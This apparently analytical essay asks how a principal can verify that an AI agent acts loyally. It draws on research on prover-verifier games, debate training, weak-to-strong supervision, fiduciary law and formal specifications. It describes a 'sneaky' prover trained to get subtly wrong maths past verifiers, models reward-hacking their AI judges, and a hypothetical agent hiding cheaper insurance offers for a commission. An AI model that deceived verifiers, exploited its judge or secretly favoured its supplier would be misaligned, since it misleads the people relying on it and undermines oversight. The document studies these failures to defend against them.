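Developers can train the strong model to produce work that is easier to check, instead of giving the judge more help. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model to solve grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

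The researchers then trained a prover against a much smaller verifier, which scored how convincing each solution was. The prover was one model with two roles. The researchers rewarded it for convincing, correct solutions in the "helpful" role and for convincing, wrong ones in the "sneaky" role.

In the version that worked best, a solution with an above-average score of v earned +v if its correctness matched the role and −v if it did not. Any other solution earned −1. Training alternated between the two models over several rounds:

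1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples with known answers.
2. The prover learned to convince that verifier in both roles.
3. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the examples and trained a fresh verifier on the mixture.

The sneaky solutions became much subtler. An early one rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one calculated how much two flatmates would each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. It laid out every step clearly, but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the number of gallons from three to four, and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

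The verifiers also became harder to fool, which the researchers tested by training new provers to attack them. After the first round, a verifier built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack within the training time the researchers allowed. One built with a thousandth stayed vulnerable for several more rounds. These results cover only the attacks the researchers tried, all by models of the same family.

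To test whether the effect applied to people, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 people check solutions under the 45-second limit and collected 15,983 judgments. As training progressed, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct more often. They were still correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for accuracy, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

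People became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's work. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline. If the result holds, the same training makes an honest model easier to check and a dishonest one harder to catch. The principal benefits only if they end up with the honest model, and in the experiment the researchers assigned the roles.

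### What happens when the judge gives the rewards

Kirchner and colleagues had known correct answers to train with. Developers often don't, and may instead reward a model based on another model's judgment of its work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed a model learning to exploit its judge's mistakes and tested whether a critic could prevent this.

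Researchers trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. When the judge assessed solutions alone, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

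In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, its author received 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so each could gain only at the other's expense. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic. Training on the answer key reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

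That accuracy stayed near its peak matters more than the gain of two percentage points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training. Debate also raised accuracy more than the judge alone did when the researchers prompted the model to behave in misaligned ways.

Debate training worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the model's accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The word limit also prevents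 the critic from fully explaining some real flaws, which take more than 150 words to explain.

A strong model does not have to copy all of a weak supervisor's mistakes, however. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and measured how much of the difference in ability they recovered:

(accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

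On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80 per cent when the training also reinforced its own confident predictions. But when predicting which of several responses people would prefer, strong models usually recovered only about 10 per cent. Weak supervision worked worst on this task, which is the closest of those tested to judging what a principal wants.

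### Models as checkers

Language models now do much of the checking. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge each other's solutions. For most problems, each judge saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model.

Wrong solutions from stronger models were substantially harder to detect, even though they were ordinary mistakes and nobody had asked the models to deceive. A more capable checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty. When the solver was strong and the problem was very easy or very hard, GPT-4o offered little advantage over a model with only 7 billion parameters.

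A checker can also help choose among many attempts by the same model. In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen had Llama 3.3 70B answer a set of PhD-level science questions 100 times each. For 82.8 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 100 answers was right. The most common answer was right for only 45.5 per cent, barely better than the first answer, at 42.9 per cent.

They describe this 37-point gap as the difference between what the model can generate and what it can identify as correct. However, the questions are multiple choice, so a model that guessed at random 100 times would almost always choose the right option at least once. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B produced at least one right answer for 95.2 per cent of questions, more than the 70B model did, but its most common answer was right for only 30.7 per cent. On a set of mathematics problems, the 70B model's gap was 16 points,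 between 98.6 and 82.3 per cent.

Weaver tries to close the gap by combining more than 30 imperfect checkers and giving more weight to those whose agreement with the others suggests they are reliable. This raised accuracy on the science questions to 72.1 per cent. Individual checkers were right only 43 to 62 per cent of the time, but when at least 20 agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time.

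The calculation assumes that checkers make mistakes independently of one another, given whether the answer is correct. But checkers trained on similar data may share weaknesses, and a model that learned to exploit one could fool many checkers at once. The 91 per cent figure also comes from answers that nobody designed to fool the checkers, so it may not hold against an adversary.

Zhang and colleagues also used models as both the questioner and the answerer in their protocol. For some pairs of models but not others, answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. In two tests where the answerer had to defend a wrong answer, the questioner rejected most of the defences.

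### Formal and informal checks

A proof assistant such as Lean gives the same result for a proof step no matter how confidently someone presents it. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2023 method *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, which turns an informal proof into formal steps that a proof assistant checks exactly.

Splitting an argument into steps has worked less well when people are the judges. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. In a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, explanations written by a language model saved people time but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

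Software tests run automatically but, like formal proofs, may verify the wrong thing. Elasky and colleagues ran debates about problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, and the arguments exposed cases where the tests did not match the task's written description. The researchers used these cases to build a corrected version of the collection. Informal criticism helped because debaters could question whether the tests were right, rather than only whether the code passed them.

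### Right answers and loyal answers

Almost all of these experiments use questions with a known answer, because the researchers need one to score the judge. The known answer may come from a passage, a set of software tests or a mathematics answer key. The judge decides whether an answer is right, and the researchers don't measure whose interests that answer serves.

The homeowner's insurance recommendation would pass such a test. To measure the $90 loss, an experimenter would need to know about the cheaper offer and score what the agent left out as well as what it said.

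Two of the studies come closer to testing whose side a model is on. Engels and colleagues used a Mafia game in which five villagers try to work out from conversation and votes which other player secretly belongs to the Mafia. As models' general ability increased, they improved faster at detecting the Mafia player than at playing that role. This is encouraging, but the villagers know from the start that exactly one player is an enemy, while a homeowner with one agent doesn't know whether that agent is working against them.

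Kirchner and colleagues made a more direct measurement by training a very small model to tell whether a maths solution came from the helpful or the sneaky prover. By the end of the first round of training it could do so almost perfectly, because the two roles wrote in noticeably different styles, but in the last round it did little better than chance. The verifier could still catch sneaky solutions by finding the error, since the sneaky role was trying to get wrong answers accepted. A verifier has no such error to find when an agent favours its supplier through accurate statements.

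## Which parts of loyalty can be stated as checkable claims?

"This agent is loyal to me" is too loose to check because it combines claims of different kinds. A homeowner who says it about their insurance agent might mean any of the five things in the table, where c is the option the agent chose and U measures how good an option is for the homeowner.

| Claim | Logical form | In the insurance example |
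|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Particular events happened | It collected 400 offers and recommended one at $1,240 |
| It broke no stated rule | Every action on record satisfies the rule | The policy has the required cover and costs less than the old one |
| It left out nothing better for me | For every available option o, U(o) ≤ U(c) | None of the 400 offers was better than the one at $1,240 |
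| It chose for my sake | The agent chose c because c served me | The $60 commission played no part in the choice |
| It would do the same in other situations | For every situation s in some range, the agent's choice in s serves me | It would still favour the owner if the commission were $600 |

Other people can often confirm what an agent did. Each insurer could say whether it sent a quotation, and if insurers signed their quotations digitally, the agent could not invent one. It is harder to show that a record is complete. The claim that the agent contacted nobody else covers everyone it could have contacted, not just the 400 insurers it asked, and the supplier keeps the logs.

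The claim that the agent broke no stated rule is also universal, but it covers only the actions on record, so a checker can go through them one by one. Interactive proofs and succinct arguments work well if the rule is formal. If applying the rule requires human judgment, a person can spot-check a few cases, as long as a handful of wrong answers could not change the result.

To check that the agent left out nothing better, the owner would need to know the other options and be able to say what makes one better than another. A rival agent could refute the claim by producing the $1,150 quotation, but the claim could still be false if the rival produced nothing.

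The methods described so far do not reveal the agent's reasons, because a loyal agent and a disloyal one can send the same sound proof. They also do not show how the agent would behave in other situations, most of which will never occur. If the agent were a short program, the owner could in principle have someone prove how it would choose in every case, but nobody can yet do this for a large neural network and a rule like "serves the owner".

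An agent can also satisfy some of the five claims and fail others. Suppose that next year the $1,150 policy is the one that pays the supplier $60, and the agent recommends it for that reason. The agent has kept an honest record, followed the rules and left out nothing better, but it did not choose for the owner's sake. Another agent might try hard to help the owner but overlook the cheaper offer. Which of them is loyal depends on whether loyalty is about motives or results.

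### Does loyalty depend on motive?

Lawyers have long argued about this question because many people have to act for others. *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* (Galoob and Leib, 2018) defines a fiduciary as someone with discretion, power or authority over another person's interests, which leaves the other person open to exploitation. Fiduciaries, such as trustees and company directors, owe a duty of loyalty, but scholars disagree about what it requires.

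In *The Motive, Not the Deed*, the legal scholar Lionel Smith argues that loyalty concerns the reasons for which a fiduciary uses their power. Stephen Smith (2016) disagrees in *The Deed Not the Motive*, arguing that the law should care whether fiduciaries carry out their task, such as executing a trust or providing legal services, not whether they do it loyally. He adds that in most fiduciary relationships, people could not act loyally or disloyally even if they wanted to. In *The Cough Drops on Loyalty*, Lionel Smith replies that this misses what is distinctive about acting for someone else, which lawyers cannot understand using ideas meant for people who act for themselves.

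Matthew Conaglen's account also gives motive a smaller role. He argues that fiduciary duties protect the performance of other duties. For example, a solicitor has a duty to advise a client competently. If the solicitor owns the house that the client wants to buy, bad advice is more likely, so as a precaution the law forbids the solicitor to act for the client.

If Stephen Smith is right, a principal could ignore the two claims about motives and hypothetical situations and check only what the agent did. This helps most when the task leaves the agent no choice. For example, anyone can check whether a trustee transferred a house to the required person on the required date. An agent asked to find a good insurance policy has many choices, and someone has to compare its recommendation with the alternatives to judge how well it did. Even if the definition of loyalty leaves out motive, the owner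 still needs to know about the $1,150 offer.

In *Motives and Fiduciary Loyalty*, Galoob and Leib consider the objection that purity of motive cannot be central to loyalty, because most commercial fiduciaries have financial reasons for what they do. They reply with what they call a compatibility account, on which a person can have mixed motives and still be loyal. On this account, an insurance agent that earns its supplier a flat fee from the owner could still be loyal, since the fee gives it no reason to prefer one policy to another.

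The philosopher Simon Keller describes loyalty more strictly, as taking someone's side from a motive that is partly emotional and refers to a special relationship with them. An AI system may have no such motive, and most people buying insurance would not mind. They would want to know whether the agent's choices depend on their interests or on something else.

Even an owner who cares only about results has a reason to know an agent's motive. Two agents that both recommend the $1,150 policy have served the owner equally well this year. But if one chose it for the commission, it will recommend something else as soon as another insurer pays more. Motive matters to this owner mainly because it helps predict what the agent will do next, which is the subject of the claim about other situations.

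### How courts replaced motive with facts

Judges cannot read a trustee's mind either, so English courts made liability depend on facts they could establish. In a case decided in 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, the trustee took it for himself. The judgment, set out in Casemine's *Keech v. Sandford*, did not find fraud. The Lord Chancellor accepted that the rule might look harsh, since it stopped the trustee from taking a lease that anyone else could have taken, but he ordered the trustee to hand over the lease and the profits. He reasoned that if trustees could keep such leases, landlords would seldom renew them for the beneficiaries.

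Lord Eldon gave a more general reason in 1802, when he refused to let a solicitor bid for a bankrupt's property that the solicitor was helping to sell. He said courts had to set aside such purchases, however honest, because "no Court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth" in most of these cases. Since a court usually couldn't check whether the purchase was honest, it would check whether the buyer was also helping to sell the property.

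The House of Lords' decision in *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942) shows how much this matters. Regal owned a cinema in Hastings and wanted to lease two more through a new subsidiary. The subsidiary needed £5,000 in capital, and Regal's directors decided that the company could afford only £2,000. Four directors and the company's solicitor therefore bought 500 shares each at £1, and the fifth director, Gulliver, found outsiders to buy the last 500. About three weeks later, a buyer took over both companies, and each block of 500 shares sold at a profit of just over £1,402.

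Regal, now under its new owners, sued. The trial judge thought the company had to prove that the directors had acted in bad faith, and found that it had not done so. The Court of Appeal also ruled for the directors because there was no fraud. The House of Lords accepted that the directors had acted in good faith but still made the four who had bought shares for themselves hand over their profits, about £5,608 in all. Lord Russell said in *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* that liability "in no way depends on fraud, or absence of bona fides".

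The court applied the no-profit rule, under which fiduciaries may not keep a profit that they make from their position. In a later case, which No5's *Case Digest April 2025 No. 8* (2025) quotes, the House of Lords treated this as part of a wider no-conflict rule, that fiduciaries must not put themselves where their duty and their own interests may conflict. The principal can waive either rule by giving informed consent. The test for profits therefore comes down to three facts:

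the person owed a duty of loyalty, *and* made a profit from the position, *and* did not have the principal's informed consent.

A court can usually settle all three from contracts, accounts and letters. Regal's solicitor kept his profit because the chairman, with the other directors present, had asked him to buy the shares.

In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), the UK Supreme Court refused to weaken the no-profit rule. Three people had taken for themselves a business opportunity that their principal had appointed them to pursue. They asked the court to add a "but for" test, which would let fiduciaries keep a profit they could have made without any breach of duty. To apply that test, a court would have to decide what would have happened in a situation that never arose. Lord Briggs, writing for four of the seven judges, rejected the proposed test because the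 certainty of losing the profit is the main deterrent to disloyalty. The judges all agreed on the result but not on the reasons. Lord Leggatt thought that the law already includes a different "but for" test, for whether the breach caused the profit, and that here it plainly had.

### What the rules gain and what they miss

The rules let a court act without establishing anyone's motives. On the same facts, Regal lost twice when it had to show bad faith and won when it had to show only a profit. The rules also reduce temptation, since a director who knows that the company will get the money has less reason to arrange a deal for personal gain. *Moving along the Continuum of Loyalty from a Standard towards Rules* argues that courts should continue to give loyalty more definite content because doing so makes their decisions more predictable, though it notes that the choice between a standard and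 rules also affects the law's ethical content.

One drawback is that honest people can lose money. The trustee of the market lease may have done the child no harm, since the landlord had already refused to renew. Courts can reduce the loss by letting fiduciaries keep something for their work. The three people in the 2025 case had made about $170 million and could keep a quarter of it, according to Blackstone Chambers' note on the case (2025), which left about $127 million to hand over.

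*Regal* is a weaker example of this drawback than it seems. Nolan (2012) re-examined the court records of *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942) and concluded that the directors were "far from the innocent victims of harsh law rigidly applied". They controlled both companies and decided how much of the sale price to count as payment for the subsidiary's shares, some of which they owned. The subsidiary had paid nothing up front for its two leases, yet a few days later the price included £15,000 for them. Nolan can explain that increase only if the leases gained value from being sold alongside Regal's own business. If he is right, the no-profit rule gave the correct result in a case where two courts, looking for fraud, had found nothing wrong.

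People can also be biased without being dishonest. Some legal scholars defend the strict rules by arguing that a personal interest distorts judgment unpredictably, even in people who sincerely try to put it aside. The same argument applies to an AI agent. If a supplier trains a model on sales revenue, the model may come to prefer the policies that pay commission without anything like an intention to cheat.

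The other drawback is that disloyalty can fall outside the rules. Gulliver, the chairman, paid nothing because the court accepted that all the profit on the shares he had placed went to the outsiders he had found. That did not leave Regal any better off. A fiduciary who favours a friend and gets nothing in return may have no profit for a court to take away.

The rules also apply only to people who owe a duty of loyalty. The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* concerned car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders, telling the customers little or nothing about the payments. The court held that the dealers owed the buyers no fiduciary duty because the typical features of such sales do not fit with an obligation of selfless loyalty, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Issues Its Decision in Hopcraft Motor Finance Commission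 Appeal*. One buyer still succeeded under consumer credit legislation. The homeowner may likewise find that the company behind a helpful assistant owes them no legal duty of loyalty.

Suppose, though, that the insurance agent's supplier does owe a duty of loyalty. The owner could then make the supplier hand over the $60 by showing from the supplier's accounts that it received the money and from their own correspondence that nobody told them. They would not need to show that the $60 influenced the recommendation, and the supplier would have to pay even if the agent had made an innocent mistake. But to recover the $90 they lost, the owner would have to claim compensation instead and prove the loss, which they could do only if they knew about the $1,150 offer.

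A principal could apply the idea without going to court by using only agents whose suppliers accept no payment from anyone else. An auditor can check for such payments much more easily than they can check the agent's motives. Refusing such payments removes one reason for disloyalty but leaves others. For example, a model might have a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition to favour a particular person or organisation, and could act on it without anyone paying for each choice.

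### Acting only on proven plans

Engineers have proposed a different way to avoid relying on an agent's motives. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs in which an AI system may act only after a separate check of what its actions would do. In the simplest version, this works as follows:

1. People write a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable.
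2. They supply a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
3. The AI system proposes a plan.
4. A verifier approves the plan only with a proof that it meets the specification in every outcome that the world model allows.

Where a complete proof is impossible, the verifier may accept a proven limit on the probability of breaking the specification. A program of a few hundred lines can check the proof. This design extends the claim that the agent broke no stated rule to its future behavior.

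The homeowner could use such a check for part of the job. One sensible specification is that the house must never be without insurance. A simple world model would contain the dates in the two contracts and the time each insurer might take to process a request. The agent could then prove that the old policy will not end before the new one begins, whatever order the requests go through in. This is a universal claim, but the model limits it to few enough cases to settle.

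A proof of this kind is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that the verifier has approved will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step has a one in a thousand chance of an error, the chance of finishing without one is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000.

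### Writing down what someone wants

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Engineers already write rules for limited properties, such as a level 3 rule that keeps a robot from hitting things. Checking that an agent left out no option better for its owner would require a specification close to level 7, at least for one person and one kind of purchase.

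Even much simpler aims than loyalty are hard to state as checkable claims. Suppose someone wants to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. A rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

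Developers often replace a vague aim with a proxy that is easier to measure and usually goes along with it. Proxies tend to fail when a capable system optimises for them, which is known as Goodhart's law. If the owner asks for the lowest price that includes the cover on their list, the agent might find an $890 policy that includes everything on the list but makes the owner pay the first $15,000 of any claim. If the owner then limits that amount, the next policy might come from an insurer that disputes most claims. An agent that can search more policies will find more of these gaps between the request and what the owner wants, even if it isn't trying to exploit them.

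Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes a broader objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several approaches, but thinks its supporters often claim too much. He argues that someone who proves a system safe according to a specification and a world model still has to show that the world model matches reality, so "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit". He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also considers today's AI models far too large for verification tools to analyse, though checking each plan avoids that problem because nobody has to verify the AI model itself.

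His best example is a proposal that a machine that makes DNA to order should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues' list of achievable projects includes a narrower version, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. An engineer could write that down as a list of forbidden sequences, but the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to include.

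The defenders' reply rests mainly on narrow rules. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the most ambitious versions may fail, but expect partial successes to be useful. They also argue that most ways of making AI safe face the same difficulty, because they too require somebody to formalise what the system should aim for. They add that if nobody can build a world model good enough to show that a system will follow some rule, then presumably no other method can ensure that it will. A specification at least lets regulators and the public see the assumptions and challenge them.

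This reply works well where the aim is to prevent serious harm. A short set of rules could stop the insurance agent from leaving the house uninsured, spending more than the owner allowed or sending their medical history to a stranger, which are the mistakes that would hurt most. Such rules do much less to secure loyalty. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more, but any plan that meets such a specification is acceptable. If 120 of the 400 policies meet the owner's rules, the agent can still pick the one that earns its supplier the most. A maximum price of $1,200 would have ruled out the policy at $1,240, but the owner had no way of knowing that $1,200 was a reasonable limit.

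A specification can replace loyalty only for the wishes that someone has written down, and people often want a loyal agent because they cannot list everything that matters to them. A good human broker, for example, would notice that the owner was about to retire and ask about a policy with steadier payments, without a rule telling them to.

### Checking the specification

Even experts make mistakes when they write specifications for short programs. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a formal specification. Earlier researchers had found that 10 per cent of the expert-written Dafny specifications in one well-known collection were wrong, and *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) found errors or ambiguities in another 18 per cent. These were simple exercises with clear right answers, so they were far easier to specify than a person's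 interests.

A specification can also be true of a correct program but too weak to rule out incorrect ones. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, a and b, but the specification requires only that the result be at least a. The verifier would approve a correct program, but it would also approve one that returned 3 or 1,000 when a is 3 and b is 8.

Zeng and colleagues detect this by testing whether the program and specification match in both directions. The verifier first checks that the program meets the specification. It then tries to prove that any result meeting the specification must equal the program's output. The second proof fails in the example because 1,000 meets the specification but the program returns 8. If both proofs succeed, the specification describes exactly what the program does, and the method never accepts a mismatched pair.

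The test is hard to pass. Zeng and colleagues had a language model turn programming problems into detailed specifications, and could confirm only about 7 per cent of them as exact. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, solved 76 per cent of the problems in an older, simpler collection but none in the new one, even with four attempts at each. The new collection required it to write both the program and a matching specification. More recent models may do better.

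An exact match still does not show that the specification is what the user wanted. Suppose the insurance agent writes a program that finds the cheapest suitable policy among the insurers that pay the agent's supplier, and a specification that says exactly this. Both proofs would succeed. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a step in which a model translates the specification back into ordinary language for the user to confirm. A faithful translation would mention the restriction, and most users would object to it. But the user has to trust the translation. Their experiments also used another language model in place of the user, so the results do not show how often people would notice the restriction.

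Noticing what a specification leaves out is harder still, because nothing on the page points to it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by finding cases in which two possible specifications give different results. The owner would then not have to think of every rule in advance. They might see two policies that both satisfy their list, notice that one makes them pay the first $15,000 of any claim, and realise that the list needs another line. People can often recognise what they prefer in an example even when they could not have described it beforehand. But an agent that benefits from a gap in the list can avoid showing the owner the pair of policies that would reveal it, so the owner would do better to get the examples from a different supplier's system.

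## Can an agent show that it left out nothing better?

An agent can also withhold the better policy itself. Suppose it tells the homeowner that none of the 400 offers was better than the one at $1,240. The $1,150 offer alone would disprove this. If the claim were true, the owner would have to check the other 399 offers to confirm it, which would take more than six and a half hours at a minute each.

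In complexity theory, a type of question is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. "Is this the best option?" is in co-NP if the checker can quickly confirm that an option is available and work out how good it is, because a better option is then a certificate for "no". Most theorists believe that some types of question in co-NP have no short certificate for "yes", though nobody has proved it. An interactive proof can still establish a "yes" if the claim is formal, but the honest prover may need exponential time.

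Some claims that nothing better exists do have short certificates. One such certificate is the earlier equation showing that 15 is the greatest common divisor of 210 and 45. Linear programming provides certificates for a much more useful kind of problem.

### A proof that no plan is better

Suppose a bakery makes bread and cakes. A batch of bread earns $20 and needs one hour in the oven and 3 kg of flour. A batch of cakes earns $30 and needs two hours and 1 kg. The bakery has 8 hours of oven time and 9 kg of flour. If it makes x batches of bread and y batches of cakes, and counts its earnings in units of $10, the task is to maximise

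2x + 3y, where x + 2y ≤ 8, 3x + y ≤ 9, and neither x nor y is negative.

An agent recommends two batches of bread and three of cakes. The baker can quickly confirm that this plan stays within both limits and earns 13 units, or $130. But part batches are allowed, so there are infinitely many other plans and the baker can't try them all.

The agent therefore sends two more numbers, 1.4 and 0.2. The baker multiplies the oven limit by 1.4 and the flour limit by 0.2, then adds the results:

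1.4(x + 2y) + 0.2(3x + y) ≤ 1.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 9.

The left-hand side simplifies to 2x + 3y and the right-hand side to 13. Every plan within the limits therefore earns at most 13 units, and the agent's plan earns 13.

The two numbers act as prices, $14 for an hour of oven time and $2 for a kilogram of flour. At those prices, a batch of bread uses $20 of resources and a batch of cakes uses $30, the same amounts that the batches earn. All the oven time and flour are worth $130, so no way of using them can earn more.

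The baker doesn't need to know how the agent found the numbers. If it had sent 1 and 1 instead, the sum would have shown that 4x + 3y is at most 17. Since x is not negative, 2x + 3y is also at most 17. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out a better plan. Poorly chosen numbers may therefore leave the baker doubting a good plan, but they can't make a poor plan pass as the best.

Mathematicians call this method duality. They have proved that whenever a linear program has a best solution, some set of multipliers shows that no other solution is better. A problem with thousands of limits needs thousands of multipliers, but checking them takes little longer than reading the problem.

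A small change to the problem can remove this guarantee. Suppose the bakery has only 7 hours and 5 kg, and can make only whole batches. The best plan is now three batches of cakes, which earns 9 units. The best multipliers are still 1.4 and 0.2, and they prove that no plan can earn more than 10.8. Earnings come in whole units, so this limit doesn't rule out a plan that earns 10. The baker can rule that out by trying the few possible plans, but the number of plans grows very fast in larger problems, and no known type of short certificate works for all of them.

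The looser limit is still useful because it shows that the baker is losing at most $10. An agent that cannot prove its recommendation is best might still prove a limit on how much better any alternative could be.

### A closed list and an agreed objective

The bakery proof works because the limits define every possible plan, so the agent cannot leave one out, and because everyone agrees that a better plan is one that earns more. In the homeowner's case, nothing defines every possible plan, and there is no agreed measure of which plan is better.

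The 400 offers are only those that the agent collected. It could have approached another 40 insurers, or asked the same ones to price a policy under which the owner pays more of each claim. A proof that one policy is the best of the 400 would not cover the offers the agent never requested. An agent could therefore favour an insurer by choosing whom to ask, and then prove that this insurer made the best offer it received.

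The owner could limit the comparison to 20 named insurers and have each one send a signed quotation for the same cover directly to the owner. It would then take a few minutes to check whether a policy is the cheapest of the 20, but the $1,150 policy might come from an insurer that isn't on the list.

The owner and the agent also lack an agreed objective. The example treated the $1,150 policy as equivalent to the recommended one, so only price mattered. Real policies differ in many ways, and without an agreed way to weigh the differences, even showing that a better policy exists is no longer easy. If the owner produces the $1,150 quotation, the agent can reply that the $1,240 insurer answers the telephone faster, and nobody can say whether the cheaper policy is better than the recommended one.

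Owners who can at least compare two policies side by side could settle for the weaker claim that few offers on the market are better than the agent's choice. If 1 per cent of offers were better, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The owner would need to draw the sample without the agent's help. Sampling also tends to miss a single rare bargain, and finding rare bargains is a large part of why a capable searcher is useful.

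### A rival with something to gain

The owner can pay someone else to show that a better option exists, rather than asking the agent to prove that there isn't one. Whoever finds the $1,150 quotation can then earn money by showing it to the owner.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition brings out all the relevant information when interested parties can choose which verifiable facts to show. They found that a sophisticated listener, who knows the subject and the parties' preferences, may not need competition at all. For a listener without that knowledge, competition is not always enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Opposition between advisers can therefore make up for what a weak principal doesn't know.

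Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) restate the condition in *Competition in Persuasion*. If, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known, full disclosure is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no party would gain by changing only its own strategy. One rival is therefore enough if it has seen the better offer, can prove the offer is real, and gains more by revealing it than by keeping quiet.

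The rival can prove its claim with a signed quotation, but its gain depends on what the owner pays. If the owner offers half of the first year's saving, the rival earns $45 for producing the $1,150 quotation. But the first agent's supplier would lose its $60 commission, so it could pay the rival up to $60 to say nothing. To outbid the supplier, the owner would have to offer more than $60, leaving less than $30 of the first year's saving.

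The rival must also be free to talk about what the first agent left out. Gentzkow and Kamenica show why with an example of two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20 per cent chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works for each patient or reveal nothing.

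| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 reveals nothing** | 25% of patients each | 40% for company 1, 20% for company 2 |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20% for company 1, 40% for company 2 | 34% each |

Both companies would sell more if both revealed information about their drugs, but each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies decided together what to reveal, patients would learn everything. Competition also informs patients if each company can test and report on the other's drug, because each then gains by exposing its rival. Two insurance agents that describe only the policies they sell could leave a homeowner equally uninformed.

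Gentzkow and Kamenica's results assume that nobody can hide a useful fact among many useless ones, which a capable agent could easily do to a person with only one evening to read them. They also assume that the parties act at the same time. If the parties take turns, each may withhold something it would like to reveal because revealing it would provoke the others into revealing more. Two agents could both end up withholding information this way without ever communicating.

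The analysis leaves out the effort needed to find information. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1999 result by Dewatripont and Tirole for cases where gathering evidence takes effort that nobody else can observe. In those cases, hiring two advocates with opposed interests either produces more information than hiring one unbiased adviser or costs less.

Several biased advisers can also help when none directly opposes another. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, each sold by one model's sponsor, and each model values a prescription by the benefit to the patient, out of 100, plus 30 points if the drug is its sponsor's. The average of the two valuations is the patient's benefit plus 15 for either drug, so it ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would.

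The general condition is that some weighted average of the models' aims comes close to the user's own. Collina and colleagues prove that if this condition holds, and if one perfectly aligned model could have led the user to the best choice, the user does about as well in every equilibrium among the biased models. In their tests on ethical judgments, film ratings and opinion polls, the best weighted average matched the target much more closely than any single model did.

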